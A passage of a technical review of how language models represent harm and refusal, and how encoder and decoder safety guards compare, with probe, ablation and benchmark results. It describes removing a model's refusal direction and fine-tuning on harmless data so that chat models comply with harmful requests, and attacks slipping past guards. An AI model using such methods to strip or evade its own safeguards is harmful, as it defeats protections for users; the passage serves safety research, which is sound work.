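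Fine-tuning can matter far more than the choice of encoder. *When Benchmarks Lie* includes two prompt-injection detectors built on the same DeBERTa-v3-base model. On the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, one flagged 0% and the other 99.8%. Neither rate is much evidence about the pretrained encoder, and the 99.8% rate would be worthless if the detector flagged harmless requests just as often.

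The remaining models are two sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet. Kadadekar tested both, and Schwarz tested MiniLM. On the matched pairs, MiniLM's AUC was 0.908, lower than that of the three decoders and even the word-based classifiers. MiniLM has a tiny fraction of the decoders' parameters, and its training to compare sentences may discard the small differences between two requests on the same topic. No one appears to have published a harm probe of a frozen ModernBERT. Na's ModernBERT classifier isn't a substitute because training changed all of the encoder's weights. Training the same probe on the same matched requests in the paired Ettin encoders and decoders would test the effect of architecture directly.

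## How instruction tuning changes the representation of harm

Instruction tuning is easier to isolate than attention pattern or size, because a base model and the chat model made from it share an architecture, a tokenizer and all of their pretraining. There are two main hypotheses about how tuning affects the harm concept. The first is that tuning creates it. A base model only has to continue text, and may not need to separate requests it should answer from those it shouldn't until it is trained on refusals. The second is that pretraining already produces the concept, because harmful and harmless requests appear in different contexts, and tuning then connects the concept to refusal.

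A probe trained on the base model can help show whether instruction tuning creates the concept of harm or makes use of one the base model already has. If tuning creates the concept, this probe should do no better than a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, and a new probe trained on the chat model should do far better. If the concept already exists, the base model's probe should outperform the word-only classifier and keep working on the chat model, where a new probe should do only slightly better. The test needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because words alone separate most harmful prompts from ordinary instructions.

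### Reusing a base model's probe after tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos ran this test on four base models. Each has two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens at one layer, standardised each coordinate and fitted a logistic regression to XSTest, then applied the same probe to the successors unchanged. To keep the probe from learning the test cases' alarming words, Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and held out one group at a time. The probe tested on the Python question therefore hadn't trained on any other question of its type.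 The text-only baseline used the same groups, and its best version, which counts sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728.

The table gives the AUC on XSTest. A model's safety direction runs from its mean activation on safe prompts to its mean activation on unsafe ones, and the "turn" is the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on chat model | New probe on chat model | Turn | Base probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Turn |
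|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The base models' probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. Moving them to a successor changed their AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027, although the safety direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Both results favour the second hypothesis. Tuning sharpened the distinction a little, since new probes on the chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the base probes had on the base models. These estimates are rough. The nominal 95% intervals include a loss of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because any two rounds of testing share six of their seven training groups.

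Balani and Panda reported near-perfect English scores on XSTest for instruction-tuned models, but they didn't hold out whole prompt types and they picked the layer with the best score, so the results shouldn't be credited to the tuning.

### Why a turn need not destroy separation

Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres D standard deviations apart, and that the old probe lies at an angle θ to the line between the centres. The separation measured along the probe is then D cos θ, which is 87% of the full distance when θ is 30°. If D is 2, the separation along the probe falls to 1.73 at that angle, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. At 60° the AUC would still be 0.76, and the separation would reach zero only at 90°.

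That loss is relative to the best possible probe on the successor, and there may be no loss relative to the base model. Suppose the centres were 4 apart along one axis, and tuning also separates them by 2.3 along a perpendicular axis. The safety direction turns by 30°. The old probe doesn't capture the added separation, but the centres are still 4 apart along its direction.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a new probe found, more than the 82 to 86% that the formula predicts. Unequal spread can explain this. Suppose the activations in the same example vary four times as much along the second axis as along the first. The addition is then nearly useless to any classifier, because it raises the best possible separation only from 4 to 4.04, and the old probe keeps 99% of that. Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, that the probe's score ignores movement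 at right angles to its weights. However, the evidence for the effect is weak, since it consists of four averages for the distilled models (p = 0.035). On the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was above cos θ in two families and below it in the other two.

The rotation of the safety direction also has little to do with harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Most of them rotated about as far under distillation as the safety direction did, and the one for prompt length rotated further. Tuning seems to shift the whole activation space, and the angle between two harm directions is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. This angle is also easy to mismeasure. Without standardising, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group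 was held out, because a few very large coordinates dominate it.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The probes did much worse on OR-Bench, which other researchers built with a different method. The base models' probes separated its 655 toxic prompts from its 1,319 harmless but alarming ones with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. Transfer again changed the AUCs little, by −0.015 to +0.053. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, and 38 to 68% of them when applied to the distilled models. Models therefore learn from pretraining partly which requests look harmful. Thresholds also didn't carry over between the datasets.

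OR-Bench also gives the first hypothesis some support. A new probe on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.815, compared with 0.702 for the base probe on the base model. In Llama the figures were 0.752 and 0.669. The score rose only a little in Qwen2.5-32B and fell slightly in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in two of the four families tuning made a difficult distinction noticeably easier to find. Tsatsos gave every model the bare text of the prompt to keep the tokens the same, but chat models rarely see prompts in that form, so tuning might have helped more with chat formatting.

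### What tuning adds to refusal

Refusal changes more than the harm concept does. The usual starting point is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted a model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean on harmful ones to get a vector r. With r̂ as r rescaled to length 1, the operation

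h ← h − (r̂·h) r̂

removes that direction from an activation h. Models treated in this way largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, tuning reinforced a mechanism that the base model already had. LLaMA 1 7B was an exception, and its training data predate ChatGPT. Some recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot replies in their pretraining text. If so, comparing them with their chat versions understates what tuning on refusals can do. But chatbot replies can't be the whole explanation, because Kissane and colleagues also found refusals in Pythia 12B, which was trained on older text. It refused 13% of harmful requests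 in a plain dialogue format and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were clumsy.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested whether a base model's refusal direction still works after tuning. Removing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Removing the direction of a third model, which another developer had made from the same base with supervised fine-tuning alone, cut them to 36%, so two separate rounds of tuning had produced similar mechanisms. The direction for the truth of statements, by contrast, did carry over from the base model. Probes for it that were trained on the base model classified the tuned model's activations about as accurately as the tuned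 model's own probes did.

Researchers can study the decoder OLMo-3 more closely because its developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text. The subspace was close to its final pretraining form after only 1,000 steps (a cosine of 0.869) and had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning did not move it further. Between the base and finished models, the moral subspace had a cosine of 0.757, while the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, which suggests that the texts were easy to tell apart. The results therefore show that the subspace persists, but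 not how well it handles difficult cases.

Du and colleagues and Tsatsos report results that appear to conflict. Both built their directions by subtracting mean activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, but Du and colleagues found little similarity between base and tuned models, while Tsatsos found cosines of about 0.83 to 0.96 after instruction tuning. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and they chose token positions differently. Du and colleagues tried every position and layer and kept the direction that changed refusal most, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the end of the prompt itself.

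### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Token position matters because a chat model's template adds tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. The model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show whether either position represents harmfulness or refusal. The paper therefore examines the model's mistakes, which are the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

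At the last token of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused them. If a chat model wrongly refuses the Python question, a classifier could therefore label the question correctly from the representation at the question mark and incorrectly from the one a few tokens later. The template tokens also seem to help produce the refusal, since Zhao and colleagues saw far fewer refusals of harmful requests when they left those tokens out.

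To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

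The second half of that result is ambiguous. When a reader of their post pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by eliciting words of refusal. A direction that promotes words like "No" would keep the answer at "No" even if it also changed the model's assessment of harm. Swapping the meanings of the two answers would remove the ambiguity. The first half has not held up in every model. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33% of replies with a harm direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but none in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once the push was matched in size to a random control.

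Other evidence for the separation is stronger in some model families than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but accuracy on moral judgements changed by no more than two percentage points. Removing Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions barely changed it. Refusal and moral judgement in Llama therefore depend partly on the same direction.

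Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much moral judgement and refusal each depend on the moral subspace, by copying activations from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs, restricted to a chosen number of moral directions. In OLMo-3, using 16 directions instead of 3 raised the effect on moral judgement from 46% to 66% of the effect of copying the full activations. The effect on refusal stayed between 22% and 27%, close to what a single harm direction produced. Refusal in this model appears to depend on a narrow harm signal and on much that lies outside the moral subspace, although with so few pairs the difference between judgement and refusal is not statistically reliable. In Llama, the corresponding effects were 79% on judgement and 85% on refusal, so the broader moral content mattered to both.

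Harmfulness and refusal are each represented by more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or an unclear request, and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on grounds of safety or policy resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Because chat models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, a refusal direction fitted to harmful prompts describes only one family of refusals.

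### Separation by token position and chat formatting

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, searched for directions that tuning had emphasised. They ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, matched for length, through chat models and their base versions. If Σ_chat and Σ_base are the covariance matrices of the two models' activations, their method picks the unit vector v that maximises

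vᵀ(Σ_chat − 100 Σ_base)v

Along such a direction, prompts vary in the chat model but hardly at all in the base model. Lee and colleagues then computed Cohen's d, the scale-free separation D with a pooled spread. On new prompts without chat formatting, d was 2.7 to 3.2 in their four main models, which corresponds to an error of 5 to 9% under the Gaussian model.

Harmful and harmless prompts also separated under chat formatting, with peak values of 2.5 to 7.0 in eight models. These are the highest values over many layers and components, so they can't be set against the figures for new prompts to argue that formatting helps. Within chat formatting, token position made a large difference:

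| Model | Last token | Mean of all tokens | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral | 2.78 | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 6.61 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7.12 | 2.05 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.32 | 2.89 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

The first token can't attend to the request, so its values of around 0.2 are a baseline for an uninformative position. Averaging over all tokens produced 29 to 71% less separation than using the last token.

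A d of 7 would mean almost no errors, but the task was easy. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and from OASST, a collection of ordinary conversations with assistants, so the separation could reflect phrasing, harm or readiness to refuse. In five of the eight models, the refusal direction lay within 20 degrees of the subspace that Lee and colleagues found. This doesn't show which of the three the subspace represents, because they computed the refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on the same two kinds of prompt, harmful and harmless, and any subspace that separates those well is likely to lie close to it.

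Activations at the last token also vary along relatively few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n directions. At the template token where the model commits to a reply, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four chat models, while at tokens within the text it exceeded 33 in the three models compared. A probe at the template token has a strong signal, but much of the detail about the request is at other tokens.

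Lee and colleagues also found that chat models easily lose their tendency to refuse. They trained several models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca instructions. After training on the largest set, Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% of 50 harmful requests on average, and every other model complied with all of them. They propose predicting this loss of refusal with a score, computed before the training, that combines separation, depth and the angle to the refusal direction. Gemma had the lowest score of the models that were safe at the outset, but a single model is weak evidence that the score is predictive. The harm concept may be more robust than refusal, since the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction stayed largely unchanged when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions.

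A researcher can also move the reading position by adding text after the request. David and Fomin tested a graded series of additions to find out why asking for a label improves a probe. On Llama, an instruction to read the message carefully did not change the AUC on average, while an instruction to make a decision in ordinary prose raised it by 2.1 points. Asking for a label based on grammar raised it by 2.0, but asking for one based on length lowered it by 1.6. On Gemma, asking for a length label raised the AUC by 3.1 points, about as much as asking for a malice label (3.2), and even adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean raised it by 1.3.

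Asking for a judgement therefore improves the average probe even when the judgement isn't about harm, although on Gemma part of the benefit comes from reading the activations at a later position. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest, as on HarmBench, where Llama's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Probes that pool many tokens also improved in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and added text. David and Fomin didn't compare base models with chat models, so it is still unclear whether the effect depends on instruction tuning.

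### What a guard inherits from a chat model

A guard built on a chat model starts with a strong refusal signal at the position from which it will generate its verdict. In most training data, that signal nearly matches the harm label. Suppose the chat model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. A guard that only tracked refusal would be 95% accurate on a balanced set, but it would repeat the chat model's errors, passing every attack that gets past the chat model and flagging every harmless request that the chat model needlessly refuses. It would therefore add no protection as a second line of defence for that model. Fine-tuning can correct this, but only with examples where the harm label differs from what refusal would predict, such as successful attacks and XSTest-style harmless prompts. *Prefix Probing*, which compares the likelihoods of refusing and agreeing openings,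 has no such training step, so the problem remains in full.

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard that instead uses the clusters at the end of the instruction. It caught 75% of harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Those prompts are all harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms. This calls for caution, given the earlier finding that activation monitors do no better than a model's own refusals at equal false-alarm rates. *HARC* (2026) takes the opposite approach and fine-tunes chat models to couple the two directions, which, if it works, makes a refusal signal a better proxy for harm.

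Developers build guards on both base and instruction-tuned models. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama-3.1-8B, according to *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), while Roblox built its guard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Comparing these two guards can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because Roblox trained on more than 384,000 examples of its own with many different policies. No one seems to have published guards trained from both versions of the same backbone with everything else fixed.

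The closest available evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 with the instruction-tuned Tulu 2 and found that tuning helped detect harm in responses but not in prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful prompts also differed little between base and tuned decoders. Both results would be expected if models learn most of the harm concept for prompts during pretraining. The advantage on responses might come from the many question-and-answer pairs in instruction data, but a comparison of one pair of models can't establish that.

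Earlier training as a guard is a different kind of tuning, and it doesn't always help the next guard. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which concerns long conversations with AI companions, fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same settings and random seed:

| Starting model | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 73.5 | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
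| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 67.0 | 69.9 | 59.5 |

An existing guard model did best, but it belongs to a different family than the other two models. Within the Qwen family, the general chat model beat the guard made from it by 5.4 points of F1. Qwen3Guard's training may have fitted its activations to a definition of harm that suits single requests better than harm that develops slowly over a conversation. With one seed per model, some of the gap could also be chance.

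## Encoder and decoder classifiers compared under matched conditions

The fairest way to compare encoders with decoders is to pretrain both from scratch on the same text. Two teams have done this, but neither tested its models on harm detection. The studies that test harm detection use backbones with different pretraining, so they can show that an encoder works well enough, but not how much of its score is due to its architecture.

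### Paired encoders and decoders on a general task

Weller and colleagues compared the encoder and decoder in each Ettin pair on MNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tried 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings per model and reported the best accuracy. They also continued the pretraining of each finished model with the opposite objective, to see whether a decoder can become a good encoder and the reverse. These are the accuracies on MNLI:

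| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder scores 1.9 to 3.6 points higher than the matched decoder at every size. At 400 million parameters, it makes about a quarter fewer mistakes. Each backbone was pretrained only once, so the size of any single gap is uncertain, but the encoder is unlikely to have scored higher in all six comparisons by chance.

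Weller and colleagues emphasise that the 400-million encoder also beats the 1-billion decoder, by 91.3 to 89.9. This comparison is less well matched than the same-size pairs. The team ran short of computing power and trained its 1-billion models on 667 billion tokens, a third of the number used for the smaller models. The computing needed for training grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the 400-million encoder actually took slightly more than the decoder it beat. A better example is the 150-million encoder, which beats the 400-million decoder by 89.2 to 88.2 after training on the same amount of text. At the bottom of the range, however, the 68-million decoder beats the 32-million encoder by 83.9 to 83.4.

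Retraining the decoders as encoders on 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that for the 1-billion model, changed their MNLI accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.5 points. In document retrieval, it closed about two thirds of the gap at 400 million parameters and nearly all of it at 1 billion. The retrained models had therefore learned to use context on both sides, even though they did not improve at MNLI.

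The last column of the table shows that encoders retrained as decoders beat the original decoders at every size, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The additional training text can't explain this, because the decoders retrained as encoders got just as much and gained almost nothing. If fine-tuning kept each retrained model's new attention pattern, much of the encoder's advantage on MNLI comes from what it learned by predicting masked tokens, and less from attending in both directions during classification. That would weaken the usual argument for encoder guards, which is that they can use the context on both sides of each token.

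### When retraining does close the gap

The second controlled test had the opposite result on retraining. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size had the same architecture, and all were trained on the same educational web text in the same order, using 100 billion tokens in the main runs. Some were trained to predict masked tokens, some to predict the next token, and some to do one and then the other.

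All the models were then fine-tuned with two-way attention and mean pooling. The experiment therefore compares the two kinds of pretraining with the same attention pattern in every classifier. It isn't quite a test of ordinary decoder classifiers, because the models pretrained on next-token prediction had at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps to adapt to two-way attention.

Averaged over three classification tasks, models pretrained to fill in hidden tokens outscored models pretrained to predict the next token by 84.9 to 82.8 at 210 million parameters, 87.0 to 83.6 at 610 million and 88.2 to 82.7 at 1 billion. These scores are means over five fine-tuning seeds, with 40% of tokens hidden during gap-filling pretraining. Changing that percentage moved the average by at most 1.2 points, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

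Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then gave two finished 610-million models further gap-filling training:

| Further steps | Pretrained by filling gaps | Pretrained on next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.00 | 83.58 |
| 2,000 | 87.08 | 85.39 |
| 12,000 | 87.61 | 87.84 |
| 22,000 | 87.47 | 88.40 |

The former decoder ends 0.9 points ahead, a gap larger than the statistical uncertainty in the two scores. It also leads on MNLI alone, 84.0 to 83.3, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the disagreement with Ettin.

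The amount of retraining relative to pretraining might explain the difference. The 22,000 steps cover about 52 billion tokens, almost the same as Ettin's 50 billion. But that is about half of the 100 billion tokens these models had already seen, whereas Ettin's decoders had seen up to 2 trillion, so their retraining added as little as 2.5%. In a related explanation, Weller and colleagues suggest that starting with next-token prediction helps more when text is scarce, because the model learns from every token, while in gap-filling it learns only from the hidden ones. The training curves fit this account. The next-token model led 78.6 to 72.5 after 5,000 steps but trailed 83.5 to 86.4 by 40,000 steps.

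Retraining Ettin's decoders for longer could help distinguish between the two explanations. If they had too little retraining, a few hundred billion more tokens should bring them level with the encoders. If the 610-million-parameter model benefited only from the early advantage of next-token prediction, Ettin's decoders would catch up slowly at best. Nobody seems to have run this test. Most decoder guards start from backbones trained on trillions of tokens, so for a developer who wants to convert one with little retraining, Ettin's result is more relevant than the 610-million-parameter model's.

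Models pretrained on next-token prediction, as decoders are, were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, which makes their results easier to reproduce. The best way to train an encoder from scratch on a fixed training budget was to combine next-token and masked-token prediction. Spending the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on masked-token prediction gave a score of 87.9, compared with 87.0 for masked-token prediction alone.

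### One text or two

The averages hide a large difference between tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and MNLI asks how two sentences are related. The table gives the lead of gap-filling over next-token pretraining, in points of accuracy, calculated from the scores that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report:

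| Task | Texts to read | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | One | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| QQP | Two | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| MNLI | Two | 4.2 | 7.1 | 12.5 |

The two kinds of pretraining perform nearly equally well at labeling single sentences, but gap-filling does better at comparing two texts, and its lead grows with model size. The sudden switch to two-way attention probably inflates the 12.5-point lead on MNLI, since the lead is only 1.9 points in Ettin models of the same size.

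Judging a prompt means labelling one text, as in SST-2, while judging a reply often means comparing it with the request, because "Yes, that should work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what was asked. If the pattern carries over to safety, encoders should have little advantage on prompts and a larger one on replies.

The gap on MNLI may not carry over to harm classification. In most film reviews a few words reveal the sentiment, much as alarming vocabulary reveals the label in easy harm benchmarks, and both kinds of model score above 90% at 1 billion parameters, which leaves little room for a gap. Results on hard negatives such as the Python question might look more like those on MNLI. The safety results so far also don't match the prediction that encoders would be stronger on replies. Minko and colleagues found that their encoder guards were weaker on replies, which they attributed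 partly to short context windows.

### An encoder and a decoder trained on the same safety data

LeanGuard, the ModernBERT guard that Na trained, is the closest thing to a matched comparison on harm. Its training set has 127,465 conversations, each labelled for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses and whether the reply is harmful. The main score is the mean of three F1 scores, one for each label, over 13 public test sets.

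Each training example also includes a written chain of reasoning that leads to the verdict. Na could therefore train the same backbone twice, once to write the reasoning before the verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The scores are means over three seeds:

| Backbone | Type | Parameters | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder | 395 million | 82.90 | – |
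| Llama-3.2-1B | Decoder | 1.24 billion | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| T5-base | Encoder–decoder | 220 million | 80.02 | 72.97 |

The controlled comparison is within each row, where only the reasoning changes. On Llama the difference is 0.07 points, far less than the variation between seeds, so reasoning did not improve the score. On T5, which processes input with an encoder and generates output with a decoder, reasoning lowered the score by seven points. Na suspects that small errors early in the reasoning chain cause further errors later on, and treats the T5 result as secondary.

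The comparison between the encoder and the decoder is much less controlled. Besides attention and size, the two differ in pretraining, read-out and fine-tuning method (full for the encoder, low-rank for the decoder). Low-rank adaptation usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but the rate for the decoder, Llama, was a third of the encoder's, so the decoder may have learned too little.

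Other decoders trained on the same conversations support that suspicion. GuardReasoner-1B, an existing reasoning guard, scores 82.05, and a version Na trained without the final stage, which uses preferred and rejected answers, scores 81.93. Against these decoders, the encoder's lead falls from 1.5 points to about 0.9. A longer training schedule alone adds 0.5 points to the encoder's score, so training details affect the score by about as much as this gap. Na claims only that the small encoder is sufficient, and the evidence supports that. Trained on a quarter of the data, the encoder scored 81.43, matching the label-only Llama trained on all of it.

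LeanGuard's other results concern how its decision is represented, and some of them have been read too generously.

The decoder seems to form its harm concept before it writes any reasoning. The strongest evidence is that training without a reasoning chain did not reduce accuracy. Na generated the reasoning guard's chain several times for each input, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. However, each chain could still contribute to the verdict even when the chains agree. A linear probe fitted to the decoder's activations at the verdict had an average confidence of 0.67 both there and near the start of the chain, but this average could hide increases on some texts and decreases on others.

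**Wrong training labels.** Na flipped a share of the training labels at random. With 30% flipped, the encoder's F1 fell from 83.04 to 80.56. The encoder lost 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost 1.55. This doesn't show that encoders tolerate bad labels better than decoders, because the experiment included no decoder-only model. T5 is an encoder–decoder, is smaller than the encoder, and has to generate its classification.

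Random flips are also the mildest kind of error. If p is the probability that a text is harmful and annotators flip a fraction η of labels, the probability of a "harmful" label is

η + (1 − 2η)p

With η = 0.3, a text with p = 0.9 gets a "harmful" label 66% of the time, and one with p = 0.1 gets it 34% of the time. The first rate stays above one half and the second below, as they would for any η below 0.5, so the ideal boundary doesn't move. The noise only makes the boundary harder to find with limited data. Real annotators, however, make systematic errors. If they mark most requests containing "kill" as harmful, the ideal boundary for those labels moves, and more data won't correct the shift.

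Projecting the encoder's activations onto one line separates harmful from harmless texts with an AUC of 0.926. Na concludes that the decision is nearly linearly separable, but under the Gaussian model introduced earlier, the classes are only about 2.05 standard deviations apart, and a boundary midway between them would misclassify 15% of texts. We can also infer little from this AUC about what the encoder learned in pretraining, because LeanGuard classifies with a linear head, so training pushed all of the encoder's weights towards making harm readable along one line.

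With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the encoder catches 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard catches 10.1%. In the Gaussian model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.926 would catch about 39%, so the encoder's result is ordinary and the reasoning guard's is unusually poor. The gap may come from the reasoning, which pushes verdict probabilities close to 0 or 1. A decoder that gives its verdict directly might do much better, but Na did not report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for the label-only Llama.

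### Encoders as judges of chatbot replies

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the 150-million and 400-million-parameter Ettin encoders on 563,216 prompt–reply pairs. Training the matching Ettin decoders as well would have allowed a controlled test of harm detection, but they didn't do this. Instead, they compared the encoders with the seven automated judges whose majority vote supplied the training labels. Two of these judges are Llama Guard 3 and 4, and the other five are general chat models instructed to judge safety.

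The test set has 42,899 replies that four recent chat models gave to 1,400 prompts from two safety benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. The prompts were sent directly or through one of three multi-turn attacks. The table's last column, the share of all replies that count as harmful, isn't in the paper. It is calculated from the other columns by multiplying the share of replies flagged by precision, which gives the share correctly flagged, and dividing that by recall.

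| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged | Implied share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Ettin, 150 million | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Ettin, 400 million | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
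| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% | 4.8% |

These figures conflict with the paper's account of its labels, in which each reply inherits the label of its prompt. AILuminate's 1,200 prompts all probe for hazards and half of JailbreakBench's 200 behaviours are harmful, so over 90% of replies would be labelled harmful. The table implies 4 to 5%. The Claude judge's results are enough to rule out the paper's account, because it couldn't flag only a quarter of all replies and still catch 99.4% of the harmful ones if over 90% were harmful.

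Either the labels describe the replies after all, or some published numbers are wrong. If the labels came from judges' votes, the judges' scores partly measure agreement with their own votes. Which judges voted would matter, since two of the seven follow the official methods of the same two benchmarks. The ranking in the table is hard to interpret until the source of the labels is clear.

Even with perfect labels, the encoders' better performance than Llama Guard wouldn't be evidence of an architectural effect. The encoders learned from the combined votes of seven judges on attacks of the same four types, while the Llama Guard models were used as released, with their own definitions of harm.

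The two encoders rank replies about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 for the 150-million-parameter model and 0.929 for the 400-million-parameter one, so the table does not show that the smaller encoder is better. Their cut-offs differ, and the figures imply that the smaller model wrongly flags about 2% of harmless replies and the larger one about 10%.

Jeon and colleagues also report much higher scores on a high-confidence subset, which keeps only the replies that no judge flagged and those that at least five of the seven flagged. Because no judge flagged any of the remaining safe replies, none has a false alarm and all seven have a precision of exactly 1. Every remaining harmful reply has at least five votes, so if all seven judges voted, their average recall can't be below 5/7, or 71%. The Claude judge's F1 of 0.999 on this subset is largely a result of how the subset was chosen.

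The encoders have no such guarantee, but they also improve, with the smaller one rising from 0.547 to 0.800. Jeon and colleagues infer that noisy labels, not architecture, mainly hold encoders back. But dropping the replies that judges disagree about also removes the hardest ones, which would raise any classifier's score.

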